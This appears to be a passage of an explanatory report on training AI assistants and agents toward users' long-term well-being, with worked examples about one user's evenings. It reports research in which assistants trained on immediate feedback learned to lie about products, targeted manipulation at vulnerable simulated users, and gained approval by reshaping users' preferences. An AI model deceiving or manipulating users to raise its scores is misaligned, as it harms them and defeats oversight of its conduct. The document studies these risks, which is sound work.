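These measures are harder to apply to a personal agent such as OpenAI's dots, which can act without waiting for a request. We can't judge whether Ruth left "having done what you came for" if she didn't come to the assistant for anything. Minutes in the app also stop being a meaningful measure, because, as OpenAI points out, ChatGPT's agent can book a doctor's appointment or plan a birthday party while the user is not in the app. An assistant that filled Ruth's whole week this way might decide how she spent twenty hours while taking up only two minutes of her attention.

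In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents to its Model Spec. As OpenAI summarizes them, an agent should stay within limits the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should prefer reversible actions. These are sensible protections against an agent that cancels Ruth's dinner or spends her savings. But an agent can't use them to choose between Spanish and the call, because she would have permitted both. She can delete Tuesday's entry on Monday, but she can't undo the evening once it has passed.

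A planning assistant would also be designed to take over decisions, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a warning sign. They rate the potential for people to act against their values as severe when a user "outsources many decisions and actions across domains". Ruth could fit that description if she let an agent run her calendar, even if she were happy with it. Whether this harms her depends on how well the plan matches what she values, so the agent needs better evidence about her than a chatbot that answers one question.

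The easiest evidence for a developer to collect would be what happens to an agent's suggestions. Suppose an agent puts ten activities in Ruth's calendar one week. She leaves eight of them there, does five, and the next morning is glad she did three. The week scores 80 percent if the developer counts the activities she didn't delete, 50 percent if it counts those she completed, and 30 percent if it counts those she later says she was glad she did. An agent trained on the first score would learn to suggest things that Ruth doesn't bother to remove.

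A company's general aims may not fully apply to a separate model built for planning. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its main, general-access models and says that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. A company that built a planning model would need to say which standard that model follows.

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown users a reminder during long sessions to consider taking a break. The two buttons in OpenAI's illustration of the reminder are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so there is no obvious choice for someone who wants to stop because the session wasn't helpful. The reminder is much weaker than the limits in the phone experiment because users can dismiss it with a tap.

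OpenAI is more cautious about large personal decisions. If someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, OpenAI says that ChatGPT should help her think it through rather than give an answer. Few people would want the same treatment when they ask what to watch tonight. But if Ruth asks what to do every evening and usually takes the advice, the assistant's answers will determine how she spends several hundred hours a year, including whether she learns Spanish and how often she talks to her friend.

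## How could an assistant be trained toward several of these at once?

A company that doesn't want to rely on one record of Ruth's evenings could have its assistant predict several and combine the predictions. Suppose at eight o'clock the assistant predicts how likely Ruth is to accept each suggestion, how much she would enjoy the activity, and how close it comes to the evening she described on Sunday. The last two are scores from 1 to 5, and all the numbers are invented.

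| Suggestion | Chance she accepts | Enjoyment | Closeness to her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The series | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| A call to her friend | 0.4 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Spanish | 0.2 | 2.9 | 5 |

An assistant trained only on acceptance would suggest the series, and one trained only on the ideal would suggest Spanish. But Ruth will turn Spanish down four times out of five. If she ends up watching the series whenever she refuses, a suggestion is really worth

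p × (score of the activity) + (1 − p) × (score of the series)

where p is the chance that she accepts.

| Suggestion | Expected enjoyment | Expected closeness to her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| The series | 3.5 | 1 |
| A call to her friend | 0.4 × 4.8 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 4.02 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 |
| Spanish | 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3.38 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |

The call now wins on both measures, so the developer doesn't have to decide how much enjoyment to give up for the ideal. If the developer had ignored refusals, Spanish would have won whenever the ideal got more than about 66 percent of the weight.

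The conflict would return if Ruth accepted Spanish more than 30 percent of the time, because suggesting it would then serve her ideal better than suggesting the call. Suggesting Spanish would never be best for her enjoyment, because she likes it less than the series. At a 35 percent acceptance rate, Spanish would be the better suggestion only if her ideal got more than about 78 percent of the weight.

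What she does after refusing also matters. If she went to bed early instead, and an early night scored 3 on her ideal, the call and Spanish would tie at 3.4.

In this calculation, the assistant uses predicted acceptance to estimate how the evening will go. Rewarding acceptance as well would be a mistake. If enjoyment and the ideal count equally, a bonus of about 2.9 points for each accepted suggestion is enough to make the series the best choice again.

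The table has no column for hindsight, because nobody knows at eight how Ruth will judge the evening the next day. Researchers have tried to supply that judgment either by simulating what happens after a piece of advice or by asking people later.

### Rating advice after its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three. Only the assistant can see which of them have the feature.

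A customer who rates the conversation immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and a false assurance makes that guess more optimistic. Liang and colleagues instead collected the rating after another model had simulated what the customer would buy and whether the product had the feature. A larger language model played both the customer and the rater, so no person gave any of the training feedback.

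The researchers measured the real value of the advice separately. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. When they trained the assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this value fell, and the assistant learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. When they trained it on ratings given in hindsight, both satisfaction and value rose.

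The researchers then tested two of the shopping assistants on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
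| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary satisfaction survey would have put the worse assistant very slightly ahead. The study is the best evidence so far that training on later judgments can help real people, but the task suits the method unusually well because the researchers told participants what they needed, the product either had it or didn't, and participants found out within minutes.

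There is no such specification for Ruth's evening. A simulator would have to predict how she will feel the next morning. If it always predicted that people would be glad to have done something to improve themselves, it would train the assistant to recommend Spanish to everyone.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. As long as the assistant's words can't affect the simulated outcome, the assistant gains nothing by misleading the customer about it. This condition holds for a television's resolution but less well for Ruth's evening, because what the assistant says could change what she enjoys or values, and their mathematics assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed.

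### Learning from what people say on reflection

A simulator would also need to know what Ruth in particular cares about. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model interview people in four steps to learn what each of them cared about.

1. The person looks at a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour, judges each one and explains why.
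2. The language model guesses which features she is using to decide and suggests others that she might consider.
3. She says whether those features matter to her, and may revise her earlier judgments.
4. The model asks about the example it is least sure how to classify.

The conversation then becomes the reward model. A language model reads all of it and decides whether new behaviour fits what the person described.

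The researchers tested this on people, though on questions far from time use. Twenty-one participants judged whether a character gathering apples on a small grid was behaving respectfully, and nine judged what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. The interviews averaged 16 and 18 minutes. The resulting reward models matched people's later judgments 68 percent of the time for the apples and 65 percent for the car. Without the second and third steps, they matched 59 and 53 percent of the time.

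Participants used 12 different features between them to judge respect, and only two used the same set. A conventional model trained on everyone's answers together did no better than chance, so a single model of "time well spent" might fail in the same way.

The interview wasn't always the best method. In the car study, a simple model trained on 30 of a person's plain answers reached 79 percent. The researchers used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so a current model would probably do better with the same conversation.

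Some participants changed their idea of respect because of the features the system suggested. They labelled the test examples after the interview, so the system may have scored well partly because it had shaped the views it was predicting. If an assistant asks Ruth whether she has considered "personal growth", she may start judging her evenings by it.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) collected people's later judgments of chatbot conversations during their everyday lives. Their browser extension, BITE, prompts people to rate a conversation when it ends. If a related email arrives later, such as a hotel booking after a chat about a trip, BITE shows them the conversation and prompts them to rate it again.

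Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. The second time, they rated their trust in the answer lower in 32 cases and higher in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

The overall fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it was the only significant result among the five qualities the researchers tested, so it could be chance. Homework made up 69 percent of the conversations that BITE captured. Email is also a poor way to follow up on Ruth's evenings, because a call she didn't make leaves no record in her inbox. BITE only collects judgments, and nobody has yet trained an assistant on them.

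### How an assistant could earn approval by changing the person

An assistant that advises Ruth every night can get better verdicts from her by suggesting better evenings, or by changing what she wants so that the same evenings please her more. It can do this without planning to, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and four colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content. She would by then approve of everything the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the start.

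A calculation shows when such influence pays. Say that Ruth would give an evening with the series a 2 the next morning and an evening with a call a 4. If the assistant always suggests the call and she accepts 40 percent of the time, her evenings average 2.8. Alternatively, it could spend ten evenings recommending the series and telling her that she needs rest more than she needs to keep up with people. Those evenings score 2 each, but suppose that afterwards she gives the series 4.5. Over n evenings, the totals are

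suggesting the call: 2.8n

changing her mind: 2 × 10 + 4.5(n − 10)

The second total is higher from the fifteenth evening on, so training would favour the call if it counted only one week of verdicts, and changing her mind if it counted a month.

Training an assistant on shorter-term results prevents some manipulation, but it also hides slow damage, such as the eventual drop in activity after Facebook relaxed its clickbait filters.

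*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that this danger also arises when models are trained. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving well with everyone else. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often it happens with real people. It also suggests that average satisfaction scores could miss the behaviour.

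*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways to choose which of a person's wants (here, Ruth's) should count, and finds a problem with each.

| How to judge each evening | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| By what she wants that evening | It can pay to give her wants that are easier to satisfy |
| By what she wants at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so there is even more to gain from changing her |
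| By what she wanted at the start | It can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| By what she would have wanted without the assistant | The assistant gets no credit for helping her to want something better |
| By what she wants that evening, provided the assistant never alters how her wants develop | The assistant may be able to do very little |
| By what she wants now, ignoring all later evenings | The assistant plans badly, and some harmful influence still pays off at once |
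| By one set of wants chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| By everything she might come to want, acting only if every version of her prefers that to inaction | Often only doing nothing will qualify |

Training on hindsight belongs in the second row, and the paper suggests that ordinary training on people's comparisons of finished responses does too. The approach in the third row can also harm people, though it may look safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that served that ambition would push him into a life he would then hate.

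They conclude that developers face a trade-off between limiting an assistant to what is clearly good by every standard the person might hold, which could make it useless, and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable, which they could get wrong. Their examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the assistant already knows what people want and how that will change. Real developers face a harder problem because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, they can't work out what people want from behaviour alone.

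The mathematics also can't distinguish manipulation from education. In one of the examples, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he then wants to see more conspiracy theories. The same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence looks like an improvement. If Ruth's assistant finds her a better Spanish course and she comes to love the language, the assistant has changed what she wants, but few people would object.

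*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that training could give more weight to people's later answers when they have thought a question through and changed their minds, and treat the variation as noise when their answers just fluctuate. That is sensible, but somebody still has to find out why Ruth's answer changed. Ignoring change altogether isn't neutral either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants fitted closely to people's past preferences could anchor them to values they would otherwise have left behind.

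### Using later approval as a limit

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a way to use Ruth's later judgment without rewarding the assistant for raising it as far as possible. The assistant would maximize an estimate of her well-being, but only by means that stay within certain limits. One limit concerns regret:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened over a period, θ_T is what Ruth wants at the end of it, D is how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the developer will allow. Once her dissatisfaction is below ε, the limit gives the assistant no reason to reduce it further.

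This limit alone wouldn't have protected Alice, because she was satisfied at the end. The proposal therefore also limits how far and how fast an assistant may shift a person's preferences from how they would have developed under some baseline, such as very little intervention or, for a teaching assistant, a human tutor. Under the proposal, the assistant also must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, must limit how much conflict it causes between their short-term wants and their deeper values, and must keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

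Nobody has tested the scheme on people, and it leaves the limits and the ways of measuring them to future work. Measuring influence would be especially hard, since nobody can observe how Ruth would have behaved without an assistant. A company could compare users with similar people who get no suggestions, which would show the average influence on users but not the influence on Ruth.

It also matters whether the limit on regret applies to the activities the assistant recommends or to how the user's evenings turn out. Suppose Ruth regrets 40 percent of her evenings with the series, 10 percent of those with a call and 15 percent of those with Spanish, and the developer sets the limit at 20 percent. The call and Spanish both pass if the limit applies to the recommended activities, but neither passes if it applies to how her evenings turn out, because she often refuses and watches the series instead.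 She accepts the call 40 percent of the time, so suggesting it leads to regret on 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 40 = 28 percent of evenings. To get that down to 20 percent, the assistant would have to persuade her to accept two-thirds of the time, so a rule meant to protect her would reward the assistant for pressuring her.

### Letting the user choose the target

Developers could avoid some of these problems by letting Ruth set the standard herself. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it.

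Ruth might choose the coach from Monday to Thursday and the concierge at weekends. She could also tell the assistant which record to follow, for example her Sunday plan unless she says she is exhausted, and add limits such as one episode on a weeknight. The company would then train the assistant to apply whichever standard the user chose.

For this to work, refusing a suggestion has to be easy, and training mustn't count a refusal as a failure. Otherwise the assistant could improve its score by making Ruth feel guilty for saying no. A developer could train the assistant to predict refusals, as in the eight o'clock example, without penalizing it when they happen.

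Anderson and colleagues don't think settings are enough, because a coach mode will keep drifting back towards flattery if the company still trains the underlying model for immediate approval. They suggest several other training signals. The one that takes the fewest resources scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view. A second, which takes more, predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The one that takes the most compares whole conversations by whether people later report less regret or more clarity. They would train on these alongside separate targets such as truthfulness, with firm limits on manipulation. They have not tested the proposal in an experiment.

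A user who picks the standard can still pick badly, as Schleef's experiment suggests, and may never revise it, like most users of the simpler version of Compass. People may not even know how they use an assistant. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 messages that 52 people had sent to chatbots, and found that the participants underestimated how often they asked an AI to settle personal questions for them. After seeing a report on their own use, participants often expressed surprise and dissatisfaction, and intended to ask such questions less. They may have been reacting partly to how the report described them, and they may not have followed through. Still, a monthly summary of how often Ruth took the assistant's advice would give her a reason to revisit her settings.

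The assistant can also phrase its advice in a way that leaves more of the decision to Ruth. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between asking an AI to decide and asking it to lay out options. If Ruth asks what to do tonight, the assistant could say that she would probably enjoy the call most, that she had planned on Spanish, and that she has had a long day.

An assistant can still influence people who choose their own standard, because defaults and descriptions affect what they choose, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant rewarded for satisfied users could also learn to steer them towards whichever standard is easiest to meet. It would be safer to offer the choice in wording that the model can't alter.

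### Burden, privacy and nagging

All of this means more questions for Ruth, who may be using an assistant to have less to think about. An interview like Blair's takes about a quarter of an hour, and Ruth's answers will go out of date. But the assistant could ask one ten-second question on just two evenings a week. Ruth would then spend about 17 minutes a year giving around a hundred answers, more than three times as many as the simple model in the car study needed.

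Privacy is a more serious objection. A record of what someone enjoys, intends and regrets would be very useful to an advertiser or a suspicious partner, and Ruth's would include her friend, who never agreed to take part. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies should collect only a little of this information, from people who opt in. They add that the alternative is training on engagement, which also affects people's lives and is audited by nobody. That is a good argument against training on engagement, but it doesn't make the record any safer to keep.

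BITE's more practical answer is to keep browsing records on people's own computers and let them choose, after each follow-up, whether to share the records from that period. Most participants were comfortable with this, though three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Each extra choice adds to the burden on users. A company could reduce both the privacy concern and the burden by keeping Ruth's answers on her device and using them only to adjust her own assistant.

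People often resist advice that feels heavy-handed, so nagging Ruth about Spanish every night could put her off both the language and the assistant. Suppose repeated reminders raise her acceptance of Spanish from 20 to 35 percent. The expected score for suggesting Spanish, measured against her ideal, then rises from 1.8 to 2.4, just above the call's 2.2. If the reminders also make every evening worse by more than 0.2 points, that advantage disappears, but an assistant trained only on her ideal would not account for this harm.

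The remedy is to let Ruth decide how often the assistant may bring up something she has turned down. The assistant could mention Spanish once in an evening, accept a no, and after several refusals in a row ask whether she still wants reminders.
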